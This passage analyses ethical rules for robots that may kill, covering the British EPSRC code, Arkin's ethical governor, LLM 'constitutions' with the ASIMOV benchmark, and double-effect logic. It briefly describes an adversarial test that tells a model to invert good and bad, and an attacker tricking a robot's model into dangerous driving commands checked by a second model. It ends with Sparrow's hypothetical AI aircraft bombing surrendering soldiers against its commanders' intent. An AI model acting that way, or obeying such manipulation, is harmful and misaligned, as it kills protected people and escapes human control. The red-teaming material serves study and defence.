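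Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped draft the code, later explained in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) how its first three rules correct Asimov's three laws. She reasons that robots cannot kill because they are not responsible parties. People kill, sometimes with robots, so the corrected First Law was that robots should not be usable as tools for killing. The Second Law became a duty on people to make robots conform to ordinary laws and standards, because even obedience implies moral agency. Product safety replaced the Third Law's self-preservation, because robots have no selves to protect.

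Most people at the retreat had pacifist sympathies and would have liked a complete ban on robots as killing tools. But armies already used robots as weapons, and the group came to believe that the code would lose much of its influence if it opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. So the group added the exception. Bryson also points to the government's interest in security and industry, since the United Kingdom was the world's sixth largest arms dealer in 2014. She concedes that the exception may seem to cancel the rule, but thinks it still matters socially that robots are not weapons in civilian life.

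The exception was thus a political compromise. It is not based on an argument that a state's order makes killing right, so it cannot help someone who doubts whether the commander in the Camp case may send a robot to kill sleeping men.

### How far the national security exception reaches

Rule 1 restricts how people design robots, not how they use them. The official commentary acknowledges that a creative user could probably use any robot violently, just as they could use a blunt instrument. The makers of the bomb disposal robot in Dallas complied with Rule 1 because they had not designed it to kill. Only Rule 2 covers improvised uses like the one in Dallas, and it refers back to the existing law on police shootings.

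In the Hostage case, it therefore matters how the robot became a weapon. If a factory built it as a weapon for the police, Rule 1 applies to the manufacturer. If officers mounted a rifle on an inspection robot, they arguably designed a weapon themselves, and the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

Rule 1 also leaves open who decides what national security requires. In Britain it would usually be the government. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), Lord Hoffmann, a judge in Britain's highest court, held that this was a matter of judgement and policy for the executive, not a question of law. Courts can still check whether the government's claim has any factual basis, but an engineer who doubts the claim has few grounds for challenging it. It is also unclear whose security counts. A British company that sells armed robots abroad could say the robots protect the buyer's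 country.

National security is also a poor guide to whether a killing is lawful. An illegal invasion might make the invading country safer, and a lawful peacekeeping mission might do nothing for the security of the countries that send troops. The exception in Rule 1 does not exclude the invasion, so Rule 2 would have to exclude it.

It is harder to tell from the wording whether the exception covers policing. The commentary on Rule 1 calls killing people with guns outside warfare "clearly wrong". Taken literally, that would include even a lawful shot by a police marksman. Bryson writes in a note added in 2023 that the British code allowed lethal robots only in war. Her reason is that police may kill only in self-defence and robots have no selves to defend.

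That reason is incomplete, because both the UN standard and American law let police kill in defence of other people. The officer in the Hostage case is trying to protect other people, not the robot. A better argument for Bryson's conclusion is that such cases are rare, and a police force that owns an armed robot may be tempted to use it in the much more common cases where only the officers' own safety is at stake.

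The line between policing and national security is also blurred. British law counts protection against terrorism as part of national security, so if the gunman belonged to a terrorist group, a minister could argue that the exception covers a robot designed to shoot him. The exception would not cover a robot designed to shoot a bank robber. But a police force cannot buy a robot that works only on terrorists, and once it has a robot designed to shoot them, nothing in Rule 1 stops an officer from sending it after a robber.

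The drafters were clearer about robots that defend themselves. An earlier version of the code would have let manufacturers or owners build "self defence" into a robot, for example with tasers to deter thieves. They deleted that phrase because they did not think a robot should ever carry arms to protect itself. Boden and colleagues note that this is stricter than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without a reasonable excuse.

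The code is part of BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots published in 2016. According to Bryson, the principles on artificial intelligence that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 contain much the same five ideas, but replace the rule about killing with one about human wellbeing. She explains the difference by saying that the United Kingdom, as a sovereign nation, could talk about weapons systems. The OECD principles, which are more widely accepted, therefore do not directly address killing for the state.

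### Two objections to the British code

The philosopher Vincent Müller agrees with the code's general direction, but in *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017) he objects that it mixes legal duties with ethical demands. Someone who reads that robots "should" comply with the law may think compliance is optional, even though disobedience could lead to punishment. The drafters also miss the chance to say where they want more from engineers than the law requires.

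Rule 1 mostly repeats existing law. European countries already restrict the making and selling of weapons and reserve weapons of war for agents of the state, and the rule's exception allows states to have robotic weapons. If the rule is also meant to keep such weapons from the police, Müller replies that this would go beyond both current law and generally accepted ethics. Since designing other weapons is legal and arguably ethical, he thinks a ban on robotic ones would need a special argument. He also doubts that roboticists can stay morally blameless by avoiding weapons, or that it would necessarily be ethical to try.

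His smaller point about Rule 2 is that people cannot normally defend themselves by saying they obeyed the law as far as was practicable. In the Surrender case, the commander who has nobody to guard prisoners is making that kind of excuse. The law of armed conflict rejects it, but an engineer who relied on the wording of Rule 2 might accept it.

Bryson's account of the exception partly answers Müller. Police lawfully carry guns, so a rule that denies them purpose-built lethal robots does more than repeat the law. It is an ethical demand of the kind Müller asks for, although the drafters neither stated it plainly nor argued for it in the rule. Repeating the law can also be useful because, as Boden and colleagues point out, designers are not lawyers and need reminders. They intended the rules to inform debate rather than to serve as hard-and-fast laws.

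Amanda Sharkey, who works on robot ethics at the University of Sheffield, raised a more basic problem in 2017. She accepted Rule 2, that humans and not robots are responsible agents, but argued that people should not put a robot where it has to make moral decisions if it cannot be morally responsible. On that argument, a state's security interests cannot make it acceptable to let a machine choose whom to kill, so the drafters would have undermined their own exception by adopting Rule 2.

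One reply is that the exception also covers robots that make no such choice. A drone that a pilot steers and fires is a tool, and Sharkey's argument does not apply to it. Another reply, which Müller and Thomas Simpson have defended, is that people remain ethically responsible even when they use autonomous weapons. But the four men in the Surrender case need someone to recognise their surrender before the robot fires, and blaming a commander afterwards does not provide that, so Sharkey's argument still holds in their case.

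### Rules for people who deploy or sell robots

In 2009 the American roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, an expert on how people work with machines, proposed three replacements for Asimov's laws. They considered the First Law an anachronism because armed forces were putting weapons on robots. They also thought it irrelevant, since robots could not reliably recognise humans or understand their intentions.

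Murphy and Woods's first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. It does not ban killing. A police force could use an armed robot in the Hostage case if the whole arrangement met those standards, including the operator's training, the camera and the plan for a lost signal. They also want robots to carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

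Because of the word "highest", an American police force that followed Murphy and Woods would presumably have to meet the UN standard, not just the looser American one. In the Camp case, the legal and military standards both allow the attack. Someone who thinks the war is unjust could still appeal to the ethics requirement, but Murphy and Woods's law does not specify whose ethics to use.

The second law replaces Asimov's general duty of obedience with a requirement that a robot respond to humans as appropriate for their roles. The robot might ignore a hacker, and ask a person who exceeded his authority to have a superior confirm the request. This would prevent people from commanding an armed robot merely by speaking to it, which Singer worried Asimov's version would allow.

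But the commander in the Surrender case has real authority over the robot, and his order is unlawful because of its content. We could extend the law by saying that the four men also have a role, as prisoners, and that shooting is never an appropriate response to prisoners. Murphy and Woods do not go that far. Their examples deal only with people who lack the authority to give an order.

Their third law allows a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to someone else. They worry that operators may have to take over suddenly while tired or distracted. An officer who receives control of an armed robot a second before it must fire has formal authority over the decision but almost no time to make it.

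In an open letter in October 2022, six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree) pledged not to put weapons on their highly mobile general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

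The pledge is therefore about a type of product rather than killing itself, so a company could keep it and still regard a missile or a police rifle as legitimate. One reason to treat general-purpose robots differently is that the same machine may work in homes, shops and factories, where people need to trust it.

The pledge has no means of enforcement and does not bind buyers. In May 2024 Chinese troops displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. It resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military, but an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and add the gun itself. Other manufacturers never signed, including the American company Ghost Robotics, which had allowed a partner to show a rifle on one of its robot dogs in 2021. Boston Dynamics has since supported the Massachusetts bill on armed robots, which would impose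 a legal ban.

### Constitutions for robots that run on language models

Until recently, engineers could not have installed an ethical code in a robot even if everyone had agreed on one. Roboticists whom Singer interviewed in 2009 objected that Asimov's laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed that obstacle because they follow instructions in ordinary language. Engineers can now put a list of rules, called a constitution, in front of each request a robot's model receives.

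Google DeepMind wrote a code of rules by hand for its office robots in 2024, starting from Asimov's ban on injuring a human being. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) described a way to generate such rules automatically, because people writing them by hand overlook unusual dangers. The team took pictures from cameras mounted on robots or worn by people in homes and offices, and had an image generator add hazards such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then wrote safe and dangerous instructions for each scene, along with rules to prevent the dangerous ones. Other steps merged the rules into constitutions and removed overlaps.

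The model could also amend a rule by repeatedly generating a situation in which the rule gave a bad result and changing the rule to fit. When Sermanet and colleagues applied this process to the First Law, the model generated a case in which the law stopped a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, and added an exception for minimising harm. The exception turns an absolute ban into something like the minimising reading, under which a robot may shoot the gunman if enough hostages are in danger. An amendment meant for surgery could therefore permit a killing without anyone having debated lethal force.

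To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes scenes of the kind just described, situations based on American hospital injury reports, and ethical dilemmas. The model classifies instructions by whether they violate its constitution, and its score is how often it agrees with human judgements of whether they are undesirable. In a hostile version of the test, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer ones.

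| Rules the model received | Agreement with humans, normal test | Agreement, hostile test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules generated from images, after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

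The constitutions made little difference in the normal test. The evaluation set has 1,140 human labels, so a gap of one or two percentage points could easily be chance. The gaps are much larger in the hostile test, but the model without rules was at a disadvantage there because the researchers asked it whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a rule. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that long and specific constitutions hold up better because they rely less on the model's judgement of what is good. Asimov's laws did worse after amendment, perhaps because a phrase like "minimize harm" requires more judgement than a flat ban.

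These scores do not show how a robot would treat a lawful order to kill, because the benchmark mostly concerns accidents and everyday tasks. A separate experiment tested whether a second model could catch dangerous commands, such as driving into a pedestrian, after an attacker had tricked a robot's main model into producing them. Across seven driving situations, the second model caught all seven commands when given some constitutions and five when given a version of Asimov's laws. But every command was dangerous, so a model that rejected everything would also have caught all seven. The experiment therefore does not show how often the second model would block orders it should allow, which a commander would need to know.

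The constitution generated from science fiction requires the robot to refuse any order that would be wrong or would hurt someone, even if the person giving it has authority. Taken literally, this rules out the shot in the Hostage case, since the shot harms the gunman whatever the officer's legal powers. But another rule forbids the robot to put observation before intervention when someone's safety is at risk, which supports intervening to protect the hostages. A third requires it to consult a higher authority about ethical dilemmas, and here that authority is presumably the officer who has just ordered the shot.

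Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, explain where these rules come from. They had a language model recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 books, films and other works, and write alternative decisions and rules for each. On a small set of questions with human labels, a model agreed with people 95.8% of the time when given one of the resulting constitutions, and 79.4% without it. The original decisions in the stories agreed with people only 21.2% of the time. However, the researchers used a label only when the human judges reached a consensus. People disagree about many state-authorised killings, so the test would tend to exclude them.

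One rule that the model derived from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". Sermanet and colleagues cite it as an example of a rule that is biased towards conflict and needs improvement. The rule is backwards for policing, because it would let the robot shoot a man who was smashing it in an empty car park, which the British drafters specifically rejected, but not let it shoot the gunman to save the hostages.

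A constitution also works only if the robot knows what it is doing. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to deliver a package on its back that it is told is a cake but is really a bomb. No set of rules could make the robot refuse without trustworthy information about the package. Asimov's poisoned milk raises the same problem, and the Dallas police could have given their robot a similar instruction if it had run on a language model.

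The researchers expect people to edit the rules for different laws, cultures and workplaces, and they present their own examples as research material, not as rules for robots in service. An army could therefore delete the ban on harmful orders or add an exception for lawful attacks. Google DeepMind followed the benchmark in September 2025 with ASIMOV-2.0, which also uses video to test whether a model detects physical danger and identifies when to intervene. The new version still covers accidents rather than authorised force.

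### How the codes decide the three cases

The table applies each code as written and follows Bryson's reading of the British code where its wording is unclear. For the constitution, it uses only the rules discussed above.

| Code | Hostage case | Camp case | Surrender case |
|---|---|---|---|
| British rules, Boden and colleagues | Forbids a robot designed as a police weapon; leaves improvised weapons to the law | Allows it under the national security exception if the attack is lawful | Forbids it, because Rule 2 requires compliance with the law |
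| Murphy and Woods | Allows it if the people and the robot meet the highest standards | Allows it on the same condition; silent on whether the war must be just | Forbids it; silent on how the robot should treat the commander's order |
| Manufacturers' pledge | Forbids signatories to arm a general-purpose robot; silent on purpose-built weapons | Same as in the Hostage case | Silent on unlawful orders |
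| First Law with the "minimize harm" amendment, Sermanet and colleagues | Allows it if shooting is likely to reduce total harm | Forbids it unless the robot can show that the attack would save more lives than it takes | Normally forbids it, but the answer depends on a forecast |
| Science-fiction constitution, Sermanet and colleagues | Unclear, because the ban on harmful orders conflicts with the duty to intervene | Forbids it as a harmful order; silent on the law of armed conflict | Forbids it, whoever gives the order |

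## Machines designed to kill only within the law

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to replace "never harm a human being" with a narrower rule. His robots would kill only when the law of armed conflict allowed it and their orders required it. Of the four claims that produce the conflict, his rule drops only the first, that a robot must never kill. *Communications of the ACM* reports that the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years for the project. He described the design in a technical report in 2007 and in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

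Arkin wrote in The World (2013) that he started from the assumptions that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems to fight it. He hoped such systems would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, without being worse at their missions. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons reject the second assumption, since a successful ban would make it false.

### The parts of Arkin's design

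A robot's ordinary control software proposes actions, such as following a vehicle or launching a missile. Arkin put an "ethical governor" between that software and the robot's motors and weapons. It checks every lethal action before the robot carries it out and blocks any that break the rules. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

A second part acts before the governor. Designers restrict each of the robot's behaviours so that the control software doesn't generate unlawful attacks. Arkin's group left this part out of their demonstrations. Their simulated drone tried to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to block.

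The "ethical adaptor" restricts the robot after it has caused harm. Arkin based it on a mathematical model of guilt from psychology. According to Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, the program compares the destruction predicted for a weapon with the destruction that occurred. If the gap is too large, a "guilt level" passes a threshold and the robot stops using that weapon. This level is only a number, and the robot feels nothing. The adaptor depends on the robot being able to count its victims, which is difficult from the air if they are under rubble.

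The last part, the "responsibility advisor", deals with the people who send the robot out. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype that first checks who the user is and when he was last trained. The user picks a mission that a superior has already approved, and the program shows him the orders to use force one at a time, with news reports of similar cases. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility. If the robot later commits a crime, investigators know who authorised the mission and which rules he had accepted.

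### The firing rule

The governor works with two kinds of rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come mainly from the law of armed conflict, and the robot stores them permanently. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and where to fight on a particular mission. The robot may fire only if this formula is true:

A ∧ N ∧ R ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ)

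- A: a human has authorised the robot to use lethal force.
- N: military necessity exists.
- R: a human has assumed responsibility.
- D: the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
- F₁ to Fₙ: the prohibitions. If even one applies, the robot may not fire.
- O₁ to Oₘ: the obligations. At least one must apply.

For D, the robot's sensing software labels each possible target, for example as a "combatant", and gives the label a degree of certainty. That certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. Even when the whole formula is true, the robot must find a weapon and release point that would not cause too much civilian harm.

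Requiring that a robot be obligated to kill before it may fire is unusual. The law of armed conflict generally permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers without obliging them to, but Arkin and colleagues argue that permission is not enough for a machine. If the robot may fire only when a specific order calls for it, someone must have written that order and someone must have accepted it. But the robot then has no discretion to spare anyone its orders tell it to attack.

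### A convoy between a hospital and a taxi

In one of the group's simulations, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it has orders to attack. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone has identified the convoy, no prohibition applies to the target itself, and the rules of engagement require the drone to engage enemy convoys. These conditions satisfy the firing rule, so the governor next assesses proportionality.

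People have given the target a score of 2 for military necessity, on a scale from 1 to 5. A table in the program converts the score into the most civilian harm the governor will allow. The limit is no harm for a score of 1, a low level for 2, a medium level for 3 or 4, and a high level for 5.

The program selects the most effective weapon and tries different release points. In the simulation, a 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20% and a chain gun 2%. Arkin's group made up these figures for the test. The program rejects every release point where the bomb would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited, or the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this value. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and allows the drone to drop the bomb there.

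The program first looks for an acceptable release point for the heavier weapon and considers a lighter one only if it finds none, so it never checks whether a missile would have spared the taxi. In the simulation, the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and a Hellfire missile endangers those within 20. The drone carries four Hellfires. If each has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, the four together have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). The duty to take feasible precautions covers the choice of weapon, so a military lawyer would want to compare the two options before the drone released a weapon.

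Another simulation is based on an incident in 2006, when American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone sees enemy fighters in a cemetery, but the governor blocks the attack because the programmers classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks and prohibited attacks on any target near one. Their rule is stricter than the law, which protects cultural property but not every fighter near it. The programmers erred on the side of caution, but enemy fighters who learned of the rule could avoid attack by meeting in cemeteries.

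### Overrides

An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction. He can stop an attack by pressing a button, but two authorised people must each send a separate coded message to make the robot fire against the governor's decision. The program first shows the operator every prohibition he is about to break, and he has to acknowledge each one. It then records the override and notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities.

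Arkin and colleagues justify the second kind of override with Walzer's view that leaders may break the laws of war only when catastrophe is imminent, and must bear the guilt for doing so. They do not recommend the override in general, and add that designers might be wise to leave it out so that the system could err only by not firing.

The prototype combines the two settings with an "exclusive or":

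| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | Robot can fire |
| Fire | On | Robot cannot fire |

Taken literally, this has a dangerous flaw. Suppose the operator presses the button to stop an attack because he sees a child. A second later the governor detects the child too and changes its decision to "do not fire". The override is still on, so the second row applies and the robot can fire. The two-key check might catch this, but a stop button that always blocks the weapon would be a better design.

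### The design in the three test cases

Arkin designed the governor for war, so in the Hostage case a police force would have to replace its prohibitions with those of the policing standard. The commanding officer's order to shoot would serve as the obligation, and the robot would fire if it had identified the gunman and no prohibition applied. It would do nothing if the officer had told it to wait, even while the gunman shot hostages. The governor cannot easily check whether the shot is "strictly unavoidable", which is the hardest legal question. The officer would have to judge that and enter the answer, and the software would rely on it.

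In the Camp case, the robot attacks if the camp is inside the designated area and its orders are to engage groups of enemy soldiers. There are no civilians nearby, so the proportionality step has little effect. The governor does not check whether the war is just or the thirty men could be captured, unless someone has written a rule about it. A human soldier with general permission to attack might let the men sleep, but this robot is obligated to attack and is not permitted to disobey.

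Arkin's program instructs the robot to reclassify a target who has surrendered or is wounded as a non-combatant and to tell friendly forces to take him prisoner. In the Surrender case, the commander has nobody to send, but the robot still holds its fire. To have the robot kill the four men, he needs a second officer to join him in an override, and lawyers will be told about it.

All of this assumes that the robot detects the men's surrender. A prohibition applies only if the robot's evidence shows that its conditions are met, so if the sensors miss a surrender, the robot treats the men as if they had not surrendered. Designers could instead require positive evidence that a target is still fighting. That would protect more people who surrender, but the robot could no longer attack the sleeping soldiers.

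### Proving that an act is permitted

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and two colleagues proposed a related approach, in which robots would perform only acts that they can prove permissible in a logic their designers have chosen. Arkin's prototype uses simple true-or-false statements joined by "and" and "or", while Bringsjord's logic can also express what someone knows, believes, intends or ought to do.

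*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) shows how a program can go wrong if it treats knowledge as an ordinary relation. If an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife, the program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer, even though the agent may not know that Moe owns the knife. A program that reasoned about superior orders would have to avoid this mistake, because a subordinate's guilt depends on what he knew.

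The paper's main result is an automated test for double effect, the principle that sometimes permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. An act passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not forbidden.
2. Its net benefit is greater than a positive number γ.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two trolley problems, with each death worth −1 and γ set at 0.5. In both, the agent can save two people by an act that kills one. The program allowed the agent to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but not to push a person in front of it. Pushing fails only condition 4. To test whether a death is a means, the program deletes every statement about the person who dies and checks whether the good effect still happens. Without the person who is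 pushed, nothing stops the trolley and the other two die, so the program counts the death as a means.

We can apply the same test to a simplified Hostage case. A gunman, G, holds two hostages, H₁ and H₂. He will certainly kill both unless the robot shoots him, and the shot will certainly kill him and nobody else.

- Condition 1: the order is lawful, so the shot is not forbidden.
- Condition 2: the robot saves two lives and takes one, so the net benefit is 2 − 1 = 1, which is greater than 0.5.
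- Condition 3: the robot intends that H₁ and H₂ live, and does not intend that G die.
- Condition 4: if we delete G, nobody threatens H₁ and H₂, and they still live. His death is not a means.

The shot passes the test. Under Dennis and Fisher's rules, the gunman's wound could make the shot impermissible, because their program deletes the wound but leaves an unhurt gunman in the room. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program deletes the gunman himself. This separates removing someone who poses a threat from using someone whose presence helps, a distinction the philosopher Warren Quinn also drew. But with only one hostage in danger, the net benefit is 0, so the test forbids the shot.

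Condition 4 gives less protection in the Surrender case. If we remove the four prisoners from the case, the commander has nobody to guard, so their deaths are not a means of freeing his troops. The shooting fails because it is illegal, and the programmer has to state that under condition 1. In the Camp case, the attack fails condition 2 unless it saves more than thirty lives. A programmer who wanted the robot to fight an ordinary war would have to stop counting enemy deaths as bad, which would assume an answer to the moral question the test was meant to help with.

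The 2017 program also cannot handle uncertainty. In logics this expressive, no general method can always decide whether a statement follows from the rules, so a robot might have to act before finishing its proof. The program needs access to the robot's intentions as well. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other passes the test. If people cannot inspect a system's intentions, they can only ask it and trust the answer. Modern neural networks, including the language models that now control some robots, are hard to inspect this way.

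### Would such machines behave better than soldiers?

In 2008, Arkin told The New York Times of his hypothesis that robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". One of his reasons is that a robot does not need to defend itself. Soldiers who kill civilians often say they feared for their lives, but designers can make a robot prioritize civilian lives over its own survival.

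Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, a risk survey funded by the US Navy's research office, add that robots do not get angry, tired or vengeful, and could report crimes that soldiers commit. They cite a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated a civilian when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. They conclude that a robot has to meet only a low standard to do better than humans.

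The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, but it does not show that robots would do better. Arkin's group tested the governor in simulations, supplying the targets, the landmarks and the weapon statistics themselves. They tested the responsibility advisor by having an experimenter play a new user and checking that the program displayed the right rules. One of the two missions resembled an incident in which a helicopter pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The program correctly showed the rules on prisoners, but the test did not show whether the pilot would have followed them. Neither test compared a robot with soldiers. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Arkin's own report, which calls these first steps "very preliminary".

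More recent military research has been cautious about the same goal. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV (unrelated to Google DeepMind's benchmark of that name) to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. DARPA did not set out to build a weapon that applies the law by itself.

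Arkin also compares the robot with the wrong human. A remote operator is in no danger either, so a remotely controlled robot has the advantage that Arkin emphasises most, and a person still looks at the target. Arkin and colleagues say that their responsibility advisor might work with such robots. An army could use the governor in the same way, letting it block a human's shot but never fire by itself. The case for this use is much stronger than the case for letting the governor replace the human.

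Armies may also be reluctant to build robots that let themselves be destroyed. Lin and colleagues point out that a military robot can cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and that an enemy who captures one might reprogram it. If an army lets its robots defend themselves for these reasons, it loses part of the benefit Arkin promised.

### Recognising civilians and people who surrender

Arkin's group assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately in battle. Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted this, particularly where fighters dress as civilians. The same robot could be acceptable on a front line but not in a city, because the share of its targets who are civilians depends partly on how many civilians are present. Suppose the software correctly flags 98% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians.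 On a street with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would flag about 10 fighters and 20 civilians, so two thirds of the people it attacked would be civilians. On a front line with 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, it would usually flag no civilians.

Lin and colleagues reply that soldiers make such mistakes too. They imagine a girl who runs towards a robot while chasing a ball. A nervous soldier might shoot her, but a robot has no fear and might be less likely to. Lin and colleagues think it may be good enough for now if robots do no worse than humans.

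But the girl is a relatively easy case, because a camera can recognise a child. Surrender is harder to recognise because soldiers do it in many ways. They may wave a cloth, raise their hands or lie down, as the three Russians did in front of the Ukrainian ground robot. A man with two broken arms cannot raise them, and some soldiers pretend to surrender to attack. A person who knows what surrender is for can usually understand an unfamiliar gesture, but software trained on examples may fail to. Any comparison between robots and soldiers must therefore cover each kind of mistake separately, because a robot could kill fewer civilians overall and still kill more people who are surrendering.

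### Turning proportionality into numbers

Lin and colleagues doubt that engineers can program the rule on civilian harm without inventing numbers. They ask whether an army may kill five civilians, or cause $10 million in unnecessary damage, to kill one high-ranking enemy. The law does not specify how many deaths are "excessive". Arkin answers the question with a table of five levels of necessity and four levels of damage, but his group describes the values as purely hypothetical.

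Defenders can reply that armies already use numbers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed approval from Washington for strikes that they expected to kill about thirty or more civilians. That threshold determined who had to review a strike, not whether it was lawful. In Arkin's program, the number determines whether the harm is acceptable. The value of a target can also change within minutes, for example if the convoy is found to be retreating, while the necessity score is set before the mission. A human could update the score during the attack, but then a human would again be making the proportionality judgement.

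### Whether programmed rules can be trusted

Even Asimov's three laws produced surprises, and Lin and colleagues expect more from the laws of war, which are longer, vaguer and sometimes contradictory. They add that modern programs can have millions of lines of code, so no single programmer can predict everything a program will do. In 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned and killed nine South African soldiers. A governor that checks commands cannot prevent such a malfunction if the fault is in the gun itself.

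Arkin's design partly solves this problem. The governor is separate from the rest of the software and much smaller, so engineers can examine it on its own. Conflicts between orders and the law also don't endanger enemy civilians, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation.

A program can also follow bad rules correctly, as the smart home did, so Dennis and Fisher suggest testing the rules themselves on specific scenarios. A military lawyer who tested the cemetery rule this way would object to it and could tell the programmers to protect the landmark but not everyone near it. The programmers would then have to decide how much damage to a gravestone counts as an attack on the cemetery.

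## How closely a human decision must be tied to the death

Arkin's robot may fire only if a human has authorised it to use lethal force, but that authorisation can be hours old and need not specify a particular person. In the Hostage case, the officer watches a man on a screen and orders his death, and the robot fires a moment later. In the Surrender case, the commander may have activated an autonomous weapon against "enemy soldiers in this valley" and then left. Both orders can lead to a human-authorised killing, but only the officer chose the particular person to be killed.

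### A person or a description

Philosophers would call the officer's decision *de re*, meaning that it concerns a particular individual, and the commander's *de dicto*, meaning that it concerns whoever fits a description. If the gunman's rifle turns out to be a replica, the officer was mistaken about him. If the weapon in the valley kills a farmer carrying a spade, the software wrongly classified the farmer as an enemy soldier. The commander had decided that enemy soldiers should die, but he never thought about the farmer, so he was not mistaken about him.

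Requiring commanders to know each victim individually would be too strict. An artillery officer who shells an enemy trench cannot name the men in it, but nobody doubts that he killed them. He has grounds for believing that enemy soldiers hold the trench, he knows roughly where the shell will land, and it will land within about a minute. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon knows less about where and when it will fire, so his grounds for the attack can go out of date before it does.

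How quickly an order becomes inaccurate depends on the target. Suppose thirty enemy soldiers are in the valley, and each has an independent 2% chance per hour of surrendering or suffering a disabling wound. The chance that all thirty are still lawful targets is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, after one hour and 0.98¹⁸⁰, or about 3%, after six hours. By then, an average of three or four soldiers are protected. In the Camp case, where nobody is fighting, the order would stay accurate for most of the night. An order to attack enemy warships could stay accurate for weeks.

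A person who activates a weapon can be at least as closely involved in a death as one who approves each target. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers often spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using a program that identifies terrorists and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the report is right, a commander who studied a stretch of sea for an hour before activating a weapon against warships there would have made a more considered decision than those officers did.

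Campaigners often describe the connection they want as "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely, with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. "Tracing" requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and to know that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

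In the Surrender case, a weapon that cannot recognise raised hands fails the tracking condition because it fires even though the commander's reason for attacking no longer applies. Even if it could recognise every surrender, it would fail the tracing condition if the officer who activated it had never learned how it worked. Neither condition requires a human to be watching when the weapon fires, so a rule requiring that needs a separate argument.

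### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known argument for a close connection. He imagines an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. He then asks who is responsible for this war crime:

1. Armies may kill in war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths.
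2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the army about the machine's limits and could not predict what it would learn to do.
3. The commander cannot, because his orders did not determine which targets the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that is unable to suffer.
5. Therefore armies may not use such machines.

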